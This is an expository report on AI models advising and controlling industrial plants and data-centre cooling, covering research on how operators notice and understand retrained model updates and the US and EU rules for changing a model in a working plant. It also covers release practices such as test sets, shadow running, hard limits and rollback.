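*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that controlled the cooling in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The researchers trained its policy on existing records. These also covered a narrow range of settings, but the researchers built knowledge of physics and of the room's layout into the model instead of exploring other settings.

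The data centre's operator at first let the policy control only 4 of the 11 air-cooling units in a room, so a mistake at that stage would have affected only part of the room. After measurements showed that the policy was effective, the operator let it control 6 units and later all 11. In more than 2,000 hours, the researchers saw no violation of the temperature limits.

The reported savings of 14% to 21% cover only the electricity used by the air-cooling units, not the chillers that supply their cold water. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly, which could shift a little of the electricity use to the chillers. The 21% figure comes from comparing one day in November with parts of two days in May. In a longer test, the policy ran for two weeks and the old controllers ran for the next two. Switching between them on alternate days would have controlled better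 for changes in the weather.

Gao, who co-wrote both of Google's posts, now runs Phaidra, a company that sells AI control for data centres. Its newest controller is for liquid-cooled AI servers, whose power use can jump within seconds. Conventional controllers respond only after the coolant warms up, which takes three to five minutes. Phaidra (2026) claims in a press release that its controller reacts to the servers' power use in under ten seconds and reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% in live comparisons.

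Phaidra sells operators a separate assistant, Prism, which uses a language model to answer questions about equipment and its data. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* lists Prism's deployment at Aligned Data Centers in September 2026. Phaidra says Prism helps people understand operating conditions and troubleshoot problems. An operator could use it to find a failing pump, but that is different from learning why the controller chose a setpoint or what retraining changed.

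Other projects are at earlier stages. *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* (Tkacik, 2026) describes a Penn State agent that learns in a simulated data centre and gives recommendations. NTT Data and Daikin planned to start a trial of AI-controlled cooling in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

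In a 2025 survey by the research firm Uptime, over 70% of data centre operators said they would trust adequately trained AI to analyse sensor data or predict maintenance needs, IEEE Spectrum reports. Neither task involves changing a setpoint, so the survey gives little indication of how much they would trust a controller that is retrained every day.

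## Experiments on showing users how an updated model differs

An operator who has worked with an AI adviser for a year usually knows when its advice is good. She may have learned to trust it in steady production and to check it after a change of feed. Retraining can make the model more accurate overall and still make what she learned incorrect.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose software predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. Its developers then replace it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make wrong decisions about some elderly patients, for whom she checks the software least.

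### A game with an update halfway through

To test this, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether each of 150 boxes was defective, with an AI's help. Participants couldn't learn to judge the boxes themselves, because the game assigned the correct answers at random. They could learn only which boxes the AI got wrong, such as those that were both blue and square. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for having the computer work out the answer instead.

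After 75 boxes, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors. For example, the AI might now fail only on small blue squares. For another group, the update introduced errors on boxes that the AI used to get right. For a third group, accuracy rose but the error pattern stayed the same.

The table gives the expected earnings from the last 75 boxes, assuming that none of the incompatible update's new errors are on blue squares.

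| What the participant does | No update | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps using the old rule | $2.40 | $2.40 | $0.15 |
| Knows the new errors perfectly | $2.40 | $2.55 | $2.55 |
| Accepts everything | $0 | $0.75 | $0.75 |

The better model is worth at most 15 cents more, which is less than the penalty for accepting one wrong recommendation. After the incompatible update, a participant who kept following the old rule would earn less than one who had learned no rule and accepted every recommendation.

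In the experiment, compatible updates improved people's results. People given the incompatible update did worse than those whose AI stayed at 80% accuracy, because they had to learn the updated AI's new errors. The payoffs made this likely, since the penalty for a wrong acceptance was four times the reward for a correct one. But accepting bad advice often harms a plant more than refusing good advice, so the design isn't unfair.

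Participants also found out after every box whether they had been right. An operator at the pulp digester waits hours for a result, so she would take far longer to learn where a new model fails. If engineers retrained the model every day, it could change again before she had learned its weaknesses.

### The compatibility score

In software engineering, a new version is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to models in two ways. An update is locally compatible with one person's knowledge if the new model is right in every case where she trusted the old one and the old one was right. It is globally compatible if the new model is right wherever the old one was, whoever is using it. Few updates meet that standard completely, so they measure how close an update comes:

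compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model gets right

In a constructed example, engineers test both versions of an adviser on 1,000 past cases.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, and compatibility is 860 ÷ 900, or 95.6%. That is only slightly better than if the two models' errors were unrelated, in which case the new model would be right in 93% of the cases the old one got right. More than half of the new model's errors (40 of 70) are in cases where operators have learned from experience that the advice is good.

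The score doesn't show where those 40 cases are. If they are scattered, an operator who trusts the adviser as before will follow wrong advice in about one in 22 of the cases the old model got right. If all 40 are among 50 cases with unusually cold feed, all of which the old model got right, the advice for cold feed has gone from always right to wrong four times in five.

Most plant models predict numbers, so engineers have to decide how close a prediction must be to count as right. Suppose an estimate of the solvent in the column's product counts as right if it is within 0.05 percentage points of the laboratory's result. A rise in the error from 0.04 to 0.06 then counts as a new mistake, but a rise from 0.06 to 0.50 doesn't affect the score. The score also depends on which cases engineers use to compare the models. After a heat exchanger fouls, a good new model may do worse than the old one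 on last year's data, because those data describe a clean exchanger.

### Retraining for compatibility

Ordinary retraining often produces incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues compared models trained on 200 examples with new ones trained on 5,000 for predicting reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The new models were better at ranking cases by risk in every comparison, but average compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%.

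The lowest compatibility score, 40%, is hard to interpret. At that score, the new model can be right more often than the old one only if the old one was right in fewer than 62.5% of cases. Bansal and colleagues report how well the models ranked cases but not how often they were right, so the new model may have made more errors in total. Going from 200 to 5,000 training examples is also a much bigger change than most plants make when they retrain.

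Their remedy is to make new errors more expensive during training:

total loss = usual loss + λ × (usual loss on the cases the old model got right)

With λ = 1, a mistake on a case that the old model got right counts twice as much as one on a case that it got wrong. In the team's tests, developers could gain some compatibility this way with little loss in performance, but high compatibility could reduce performance a lot. The team also tried training the new model to imitate the old one, but this encouraged it to copy the old model's mistakes as well.

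At a plant, this method could hold back a necessary change. If most of the training data come from before the exchanger fouled, the extra penalty pulls the new model towards answers that were right for a clean exchanger.

### When nobody announces the update

*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people notice a model update without being told. The study asked 252 people to identify soldiers and others in American Civil War portraits. In each of eight rounds, a facial recognition model searched a database for possible matches, and the participant decided which, if any, showed the same person. Each round used either a 2017 model or a better one from 2021, chosen at random, and participants were not told which. After every round but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous round.

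Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it hadn't. The old model returned 378 possible matches on average and the new one 20. Participants could see these counts when they compared the models, but they relied on how accurate each model had seemed.

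Changes were hard to notice in this task because there were only eight rounds and most used a new portrait. An operator who sees the same column every day has a much better basis for comparison. But the advice she sees also changes when the feed or the limits change, so she could mistake a new model for normal variation in the old one, as some participants did. If models are updated without notice, operators should be expected to make this mistake and also the opposite one, blaming a new model when the plant has changed.

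People benefited from the better model without recognising it. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated its accuracy at 34 on average and the old model's at 18. They found 62.6% of the correct matches among its results, compared with 56.1% for the old model, and their rate of false identifications stayed about the same. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but these percentages leave out the matches that the models failed to retrieve. In a separate benchmark, the old model retrieved 54% of correct matches and the new one 76%. If those rates held in the experiment, people found roughly 30% of all correct matches with the old model and 48% with the new one.

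In a second study, ten regular users of a website for identifying such portraits could switch between the two models for two weeks, and they knew which was new. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. Mohanty and colleagues had not told the users how the models differed, and the users' theories conflicted. Some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time. One user thought the new model could read writing on the photos. So telling experienced users only that a model is new may leave them guessing about what it does differently.

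### When the explanation changes but the advice doesn't

Retraining can also change an explanation without changing the recommendation. If two gauges on a tank always agree, the old model may rely on one and the new model on the other, so the attribution chart looks different.

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, isolated this effect. Their participants, also from Mechanical Turk, made a series of decisions with help from an AI that was updated halfway through. Everyone saw the same explanations in the first half. In the second half, the explanations resembled the earlier ones closely for some participants and much less for others. Everyone received the same recommendations throughout.

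One experiment was about poisonous mushrooms, which most people know little about. The other was about whether borrowers would repay a loan, where people have some idea of what matters. In one version of the loan experiment, the new explanations fitted common knowledge better as the change got bigger, and in the other they fitted it worse.

Participants noticed the changes in both experiments, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that this affected how often they followed the advice. In the loan experiment, however, participants' stated trust and satisfaction rose when the new explanations fitted their knowledge better and fell when they fitted it worse, partly because participants thought the model's accuracy had changed.

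Operators know far more about their plant than these participants knew about loans, so the effect on their stated trust could be stronger. A drop in trust would sometimes be justified, such as when a new model starts to rely on a sensor that the operator knows is faulty. But if a plant surveyed its operators after an update, higher trust might mean only that the explanations looked more familiar than before.

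### Subtracting one attribution from another

One way to describe an update is to explain the same case with both versions and subtract. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, define the difference for each input as

change in attribution = new model's attribution − old model's attribution

They compute each attribution by replacing one input with a typical value, such as its average in the training data, and measuring how much the output drops. In a constructed example for the column's solvent estimate, in percentage points:

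| Input | Old model | New model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom temperature | −0.08 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| Steam flow | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Feed flow | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Total | −0.12 | −0.11 | +0.01 |

The two estimates might differ by only 0.01, so an operator would see almost no change on her screen. But the new model relies less on the thermometer and more on the steam meter, so she now has more reason to worry about a faulty steam meter.

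This method can miss a change completely. If retraining added 0.05 to every estimate, each attribution would stay the same and the last column would contain only zeros. Hemmat and Fatemi include a check that would catch this by comparing the sum of the changes with the actual difference between the two outputs. They treat a large gap as a warning that inputs have joint effects the method can't divide, but a constant shift produces a gap too.

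They tried the method on 45 pairs of models, using small public datasets on tumours, wine and handwritten digits. Cosmetic changes to the settings left the ten most important inputs the same. After some deeper changes, such as using a different type of curve to separate the classes, cases with larger changes in output also had larger changes in attribution, with an almost perfect correlation (up to 0.998).

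The two models in each pair learned from the same data and differed only in their settings. Plants mostly retrain models because the data have changed, and this test didn't cover that case.

Some of the large changes may also come from how the method scores predictions. Random forests and nearest-neighbour models, which changed most on average, often classify by counting votes, and the method converts the share of votes to log-odds. With five neighbours, losing one vote from a unanimous result would reduce the score from about 21 to 1.4 if the software avoids dividing by zero in the way the paper describes. A small change in the votes would then look like a large change in what the model relies on.

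Hemmat and Fatemi suggest thresholds for sorting updates. They would treat an update as safe to deploy if its attributions barely change. They would let an update with larger changes proceed if those changes follow the output closely, accuracy improves and a person makes a short spot check. The constructed update with 40 new errors could pass, since its accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. An update that changes almost nothing could also pass, even if the plant has changed and the old model is now wrong. They haven't tested the thresholds with people and list this as future work.

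### Rules for where two versions disagree

Operators may find it more useful to know when the updated model's advice differs from the old model's than to know which inputs now matter more. An engineer can run both models on past readings, mark each case as "agree" or "disagree", and train a small decision tree to predict the mark.

In the example of 1,000 cases, suppose the tree finds the rule "feed below 10 °C". It covers 48 cases, and the versions disagree in 42 of them. According to the laboratory results, the old model was right in 34 of these and the new one in 8. The operator can be told to check the new advice when the feed is cold. This instruction covers 34 of the 40 new errors.

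The rule shows only where the versions disagree, and the engineer needs the laboratory results to tell which is right. A simple rule may also leave out scattered errors, like the other six here. A longer list of rules would cover more of them, but operators would find it harder to remember. Bansal and colleagues found that people learned an AI's errors more easily when fewer features defined them.

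### Running both versions from the same state

For a policy that takes one action after another, the first difference may matter less than what follows. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, find and compare such differences in a simulator:

1. Run the first policy and check at every step what the second would do.
2. When the second would act differently, let it take over for a fixed number of steps and record where it ends up.
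3. Return to the point of disagreement and continue with the first policy.
4. Repeat the process with the policies' roles reversed.
5. Rank the disagreements by how much better one end state is than the other, and show the top five as video clips.

The method scores each end state by adding the two policies' estimates of how good it is. If one policy overtakes on the left and the other on the right, the car may soon reach the same position either way, so the disagreement ranks low. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes collecting disagreements in the same way.

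Amitai and Amir asked 74 people to pick the better of two players of Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. One group saw the clips of disagreements, and the other saw separate highlights of each player. Some people in the second group were misled by a clip in which the best player hopped between logs and looked indecisive. The group that saw disagreements chose correctly more often for all three pairs of players. In a second study, 45 people judged the driving styles of simulated cars. The clips of disagreements clearly helped in only one comparison, mostly because one of the separate highlights was misleading. People's confidence and satisfaction didn't differ significantly in either study.

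The method would need two changes before it could be used in a plant. It counts any difference in action as a disagreement, but two controllers that set temperatures will nearly always differ by a fraction of a degree, so engineers would have to set a minimum difference. It also compares only the end states. If one policy let the pressure exceed its limit for a minute and then brought it back, the two runs could end in the same state and the violation would not appear among the clips.

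### Four ways to show an update

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, used updates to a single agent to test side-by-side runs. They recruited 308 people online and analysed results from the 280 who gave relevant feedback and passed an attention check. The agent moved around a grid to a goal. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for each move.

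In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected moves they disagreed with. The software then chose, from a small set of policies trained beforehand, the one that best matched their corrections so far. The researchers warned participants that this new version could be worse. What participants saw next depended on their group.

| Group | People | What they saw after an update |
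| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice only | 69 | A message that the agent had been updated |
| Same board | 62 | Both versions on the board where they had just made corrections |
| Random board | 76 | Both versions on one of 18 varied boards, picked at random |
| Most contrasting board | 73 | Both versions on the board where their scores differed most |

The last three groups could accept or reject the new version. In the group that got only a notice, the new version automatically replaced the old one. The new version was better on the familiar board in 74% of cases and better on average over the 18 boards in 65%.

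Seeing a replay of the same board helped people judge that board. When the update was an improvement, the same-board group chose correctly for the familiar board 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the group that saw the most contrasting board.

For updates that made the agent worse overall, the result was reversed. People made the right choice 72.7% of the time with the most contrasting board, but only 42.0% of the time with the familiar board, where they accepted most of the harmful updates. The replay on the familiar board was accurate, but an update can improve the agent on the board where someone has just corrected it and make it worse on most others.

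Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the displays. Average questionnaire scores were 4.98 for the replay on the same board, 4.90 for the most contrasting board and 4.61 for a random board. People rated the replay significantly higher on one question, which asked whether the explanations showed how their feedback had changed the agent. A plant that chose its display by asking operators which one they liked could easily choose the replay.

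At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a bonus. By then, the group that saw the most contrasting boards had better agents than the random-board and notice-only groups. It also relied on the agent more often, though only the difference from the random-board group was clearly significant (p = 0.02). It was the only group in which participants who handed over control had better agents than those who didn't, which is some evidence of calibrated trust. The researchers measured reliance only once, so they can't show how trust changed from update to update.

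The analysis of the accept-or-reject choices appears to treat several choices by the same person as independent, but a 30-percentage-point gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

A more basic limitation is that the software needed both versions' scores on all the boards to find the most contrasting one. With those scores, it could have reported which version was better on average. A demonstration is more useful when people care about something the score leaves out, such as wear on a pump.

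The most contrasting example can also mislead. Suppose a new version scores 1 point more than the old one on 17 boards and 6 points less on an eighteenth. It is better on average, but people would see only the board where it does worse, and might reject a good update. In a plant, though, the one bad case could be a start-up in which the column floods, and operators would need to see it.

### What a plant could take from this

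None of the participants in these experiments were plant operators, who may be better at spotting a bad update but also more set in their habits.

Still, a plant could try showing operators more than a familiar case. After retraining the column's adviser, engineers could run both versions on the past year's readings and pick out the times when their recommendations differed most. The operator might see that on a normal afternoon the old version recommends 116.5 °C and the new one 116.8 °C, but on a January morning with cold feed they recommend 117 °C and 121 °C.

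Engineers should check the sensor readings before showing her the January case, because the biggest difference in a year of data may come from a broken sensor. They should also tell her how often the versions differ by that much, since a difference that occurs for two hours a year needs a different response from one that occurs every night.

Engineers can use past data to check whether the new solvent estimates are better, because the laboratory measured the true values. But they need a simulation or a cautious trial to judge whether 121 °C would have been a better setting. Sensitivity tests like those used on the cooling plants could also reveal some of the new model's errors before the operator sees the comparison.

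To test such a display, researchers could let operators use an adviser in a simulated plant until they had learned its weak points, and then update it. Some operators would see a familiar case and others the most contrasting one. Half of the updates should make the advice worse, and some should improve its average accuracy but make it worse in a situation where operators had learned to trust it. The researchers would count how much good and bad advice each group accepted in the first hours after the update and a few weeks later.

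## Rules for changing a model in a working plant

After comparing a retrained adviser with the old one, engineers still have to decide whether to release it. Official rules may specify what they must check and whom they must tell before release, depending on what the plant makes and where it is. The four relevant texts are the US process safety rule, a draft EU annex for drug makers, guidance from cybersecurity agencies and the EU AI Act. As of October 2026, only the US rule binds plants when they change a model.

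### Management of change in US plants

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued the rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in 1992, and the official text lists no amendment after February 2013. The rule applies to processes that hold more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals and, with some exceptions, to those with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one place. It normally covers a refinery, but usually not a plant that only chills water for buildings.

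Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and must consider five points before any such change. The table applies these points to the distillation column's adviser, assuming engineers have retrained it because the heat exchanger is fouled.

| Point to consider | For the retrained adviser |
| --- | --- |
| Technical basis | Deposits on the exchanger made the old model's forecasts of steam use too low |
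| Effect on safety and health | The new version recommends up to 121 °C when the feed is cold, so engineers check the pressure at that temperature |
| Operating procedures | The written range for this setpoint ends at 119 °C |
| Time period | Until technicians clean the exchanger |
| Authorisation | A named manager approves the release |

The employer must also inform and train the affected operators, maintenance workers and contractors before the process, or the changed part of it, starts up. If only the model changes, the column keeps running and there is no start-up, so the sensible reading is that training has to come before the new version gives its first recommendation.

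The rule therefore requires an explanation of the change, but not of individual recommendations. It doesn't specify how much workers have to learn. A notice that version 8 has replaced version 7 would inform them but hardly train them. In the portrait-matching study, experienced users who knew only that a model was new formed conflicting theories about it.

Operator training also limits how often a plant can change its model. With five crews on rotating shifts, some operators will be on their days off whenever a new version is ready. A plant that retrained its model every night could not train every operator on each version.

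### Whether a retrained model counts as a change

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. An identical new pump qualifies. The rule doesn't mention AI models, but one of its appendices, *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, lists revisions to computer programs as an example of equipment changes. This suggests that swapping the model counts as a change, at least if the software acts on a covered process.

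Plant staff could reply that retraining changes only the numbers inside the program. Whether the new model is a replacement in kind would then depend on how engineers wrote the specification. If it requires only that the adviser be a neural network with 40 inputs, every retrained version satisfies it, including a dangerous one. If it requires the solvent estimate to be within 0.05 percentage points of the laboratory result in each kind of operation, and recommendations to stay between 115 and 119 °C, a version that meets those requirements could reasonably be called a replacement in kind.

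Even then, the exemption would let the plant skip the training, and operators might keep trusting the adviser in situations where it has become worse. A practical compromise is to give the retraining procedure, tests and limits one full review. Each new version would then need a short check and a notice of where its advice differs from the previous version's. A version that fails a test or needs wider limits would require another full review. This is an unofficial interpretation of the rule, and it is easier to defend for an adviser than for a closed-loop system.

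### The draft annex for drug manufacture

Drug makers may soon have rules written specifically for AI. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, has posted a six-page draft, *Annex 22*, that would add AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. The public consultation ran from July to October 2025. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a vendor's report, found that the draft was still not final by August 2026.

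The draft covers models that can directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Of these, it accepts only static models, whose parameters stay fixed in operation, that always give the same output for the same inputs. It advises against using large language models or models that learn continuously and automatically during use.

Engineers can retrain a static model and release the result as a new static version. They must document any change to the model, the system around it or the process, and evaluate whether the model needs another test. If they decide not to test it again, they must fully justify that decision. Installing a new thermometer could therefore require an evaluation even if the model hasn't changed. An adviser that was automatically retrained and released every night would probably count as a learning model, even though its parameters stayed fixed during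 the day.

The draft has a lot to say about test data:

- The data must represent the full range of intended use, including rare variations, with enough cases in every subgroup to give adequate statistical confidence.
- The people who develop the model must not have had access to the test data.
- The plant must record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times.
- An expert in the process must define the pass marks before the test starts, and they must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces.

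As part of the test, the system must also record which inputs contributed to each decision, using methods such as SHAP where applicable, and someone must review these attributions before the plant approves the results. The reviewer could reject a model that relies on a sensor it should ignore. The draft doesn't require anyone to show the attributions to operators during production or to explain how a new version differs from the old one.

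If a plant tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision, the draft requires the plant to define the operator's responsibility and to monitor her training and performance as it would for any manual task. Depending on the risk, she may have to check every output. The experiments on reliance suggest that this monitoring matters, because people often accept wrong advice. A plant could meet the monitoring requirement by counting how often operators accept good and bad recommendations.

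### Objections to freezing models

In its comments on the draft annex, ISPE (the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering) objects to allowing only static models. It asks the annex to set expectations for learning models, even in critical applications, instead of excluding them. It argues that the annex should leave room for future technology, such as models that validate themselves, and consider where people need to step in. Freezing a model is also risky, because the model becomes less accurate as the plant changes.

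Supporters of the limit reply that drug makers must be able to reproduce their results. GMP Insiders' *Annex 22 Draft* calls the predictability of fixed models essential for this reason. Scilife, a software vendor, points out that the draft annex still lets a plant introduce a retrained model as a controlled change.

The European Medicines Agency hasn't decided whether to allow generative AI in medicines manufacturing. According to the agency's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*, the consultation suggested support for allowing it. The agency invited experts to present evidence at an open workshop session on 30 June 2026 and set aside a closed session the next day for its drafting group to review their contributions. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing the exclusion of generative AI. The workshop didn't amend the draft, according to Scilife.

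Both sides accept that models will change, but they disagree about whether software can approve a new version or people have to. Self-validation would require enough evidence about each version before it goes into use, and that evidence is hard to collect if versions last only a day.

### The cybersecurity agencies' guidance

The guidance from CISA and its partner agencies covers operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. It is voluntary and applies to a much wider range of plants than the draft annex. It recommends updating models regularly and validating them in simulated environments before each deployment.

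The agencies suggest that operators request clear documentation of how the AI reached a given decision, and that plants use interpretable models where possible. But they write that explanation tools are meant to help AI developers, and that it is an open question whether such techniques are adequate for operational technology. They also advise training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or what they can see and hear. These checks would help with the drifting thermometer.

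The guidance calls for plants to set operating bounds that would reveal changes affecting safety or performance, and to log the AI's inputs and outputs. It doesn't call for an explanation of a model change. The logs would be much more useful if each entry included the model's version number.

For purchased software, CISA advises plants to negotiate contracts that require vendors to give explicit details of their AI features, including where the models are hosted. The vendor should also disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice. A clause against unannounced updates would also help, because a vendor that hosts the model could replace it without anyone in the control room knowing.

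### Which plants the EU AI Act covers

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. A plant's software can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including safety components in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres. An AI safety component in a product covered by these laws is high-risk if the product needs an assessment by an outside body.

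Both routes depend on what counts as a safety component, and the EU narrowed the definition in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The regulation's introduction excludes systems intended only to assist users, optimise performance or automate work, so an adviser intended only to save steam has no safety function.

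The adviser could still be a safety component, because the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. If an independent safety system would stop the column before a bad setpoint does harm, the adviser is probably outside the definition. It is harder to argue that a closed-loop controller is outside it if the controller could damage equipment before anything shut it down. But a safety component in a chemical works is high-risk only if it also falls under one of the two annexes.

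The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I. It also took machinery out of the main regime, and the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation by August 2028.

When the duties begin, Article 13 will require providers to make their systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, limitations and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Neither article requires a separate explanation with every recommendation.

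The Act is more open to learning models than the draft annex is. A provider can describe in advance how a model may change, have those changes assessed with the original system, and then make them without a new assessment. The instructions must list the planned changes, but the provider doesn't have to explain each new version to operators.

Systems on the market before the dates above come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment doesn't say whether retraining is such a change. Retraining the same network on new data seems less likely to qualify than adding new inputs or switching from advising operators to closed-loop control.

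Companies that provide or use any AI system, including an ordinary advisory system, must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though the amended text doesn't require them to guarantee a particular level.

| Text | Status in October 2026 | Explanation of a single output | Explanation of a model change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US management of change | In force | Not required | Required if the new model counts as a change |
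| Draft Annex 22 | Not adopted | For reviewers during testing | Not required, but the plant must document the change and consider a retest |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Recommended | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Users must be able to interpret outputs | Only a list of changes planned in advance |

None of the four requires a plant to show operators where the old and new versions would give different advice.

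### How many clean trials a new version needs

The draft annex asks for adequate statistical confidence but gives no number. A simple calculation shows how much evidence that could take. Treat each recommendation as a trial, and suppose that a new version gets through n independent trials without a harmful one. If its true rate of harmful recommendations is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

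(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To bound the rate at 0.1%, a plant needs 3,000 clean trials. If one trial is harmful, the plant needs about 4,700 in total.

An adviser that makes a recommendation every five minutes makes 288 a day, so it needs 10.4 days to make 3,000. If engineers retrain the model daily, each version makes only 288 recommendations before they replace it. Even if none of these is harmful, that record bounds the rate of harmful recommendations at only about 1%, which would still allow three a day.

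Even a 0.1% target is lenient, because at 288 recommendations a day it allows about two harmful ones a week. Showing that harmful recommendations happen less than once a year would require running the same version for three years without one.

The trials aren't independent either. Recommendations made five minutes apart have the same feed, weather and sensor faults, so twelve good ones in an hour may provide little more evidence than one. The table shows how long 3,000 independent trials would take if all the recommendations within a period counted as one trial.

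| Conditions stay much the same for | Independent trials a day | Time for 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 10.4 days |
| 1 hour | 24 | 125 days |
| 8 hours | 3 | 1,000 days |

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials, so ten days without a failure in July provide almost no evidence about how the model will perform with cold feed in January.

A plant could instead treat each nightly version as one trial of the retraining procedure. If 300 versions in a row cause no harm, the share of versions that cause harm is probably below 1%. This is useful evidence, but consecutive versions learn from nearly the same data, so they aren't independent trials. The 301st could still cause harm if a sensor failed during the night and the model learned from the faulty readings.

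### Testing on stored cases

Live trials are slow, so a plant can keep a fixed set of past situations and run every new version of the model on it. A computer can run 3,000 cases in minutes, and engineers can choose them to include winters, upsets and changes of feed. Compatibility scores work on stored data, and so does BCOOLER's release test, which compared predicted responses with expected ones.

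The same 3/n bound applies to each subgroup. If only 30 of the 3,000 cases are start-ups, finding no harmful advice in them bounds the rate of harmful advice during start-ups at about 10%. Bounding it at 1% would take 300 start-ups, and a plant with four a year would need 75 years to record them. A simulator can supply more, but the draft annex advises against generated test data unless the plant can fully justify using them.

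Engineers can score the solvent estimate against stored laboratory results, but they can't use those results to score a setpoint that was never tried in the plant. To evaluate recommendations, they have to rely on simulation, expert judgement or limits that no good recommendation would break.

A test set also becomes less reliable with use. If each of 20 nightly versions would give harmful advice in 0.1% of cases, each has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-case test without giving any. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes, though none is better than the rest. This is a good reason to record how many times engineers have used the test set. A team that retrains on everything it has collected, as BCOOLER's did, must also keep the test cases out of training.

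### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new version computes recommendations from live readings, but nobody acts on them and the old version stays in use. Engineers can see whether the new version handles missing readings, today's feed and the real data connections, none of which a test on stored data fully reproduces. CISA similarly recommends starting on test equipment, moving to realistic systems outside production, and going into production only after sufficient testing on those systems.

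The most useful cases are those where the versions disagree. If their setpoints differ by more than 1 °C in 2% of recommendations, there are about six such cases a day, few enough for an engineer and an operator to discuss. These cases could also serve as the examples in the notice to the other crews.

Shadow running can't show what the new version's advice would have led to. It also tests the new version only under the conditions that the old version and the operators create. In closed loop, the new version might steer the column into a region that the old one never entered, where its predictions would be untested.

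The version has to stay fixed while it runs in shadow, or the record will mix results from several models. A plant could train a new candidate every night, run one in shadow for two weeks, and release it only if the disagreements look justified. The model in use would then be at least two weeks old, which is a drawback when a heat exchanger fouls quickly.

### Limits and rollback

Hard limits make a bad recommendation less likely to do damage, so the plant can accept weaker evidence about each version of the model. At the column, software outside the model could block any setpoint above 119 °C and any move of more than 1 °C in two hours. If the retrained version recommended 121 °C on a cold morning, the setpoint would stop at 119 °C until someone reviewed the recommendation. Evidence that these limits work carries over from one version to the next, because retraining doesn't change them.

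Limits also have weaknesses. A limit on the thermometer's reading doesn't protect the column if the thermometer reads low, so an important limit should also use a second instrument. Several moves that are each permitted can together lead to a bad state. And if people keep tightening the limits, the adviser may have no room to improve anything, as with the optimiser Boder found at the refinery.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model when the new one performs badly. Engineers have to keep the old model together with its settings and the software that prepares its inputs, and they should practise the switch before they need it. CISA advises plants to keep a restorable backup of a known good state, and to cover in their incident plans how to bypass or replace the AI.

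The old version of the model may no longer fit the plant. If engineers retrained the model because the exchanger had fouled, rolling back restores a model of a clean exchanger. So the plant also needs a fallback that doesn't depend on either version, such as fixed setpoints that the operator chooses and the basic controllers hold.

Rollback also can't undo what happened before anyone noticed the problem. At the pulp digester, the result of a recommendation appears six hours later, so an adviser that made one every five minutes would make 72 before the result of the first appeared. A slow process therefore needs tighter limits and longer shadow running than a fast one.

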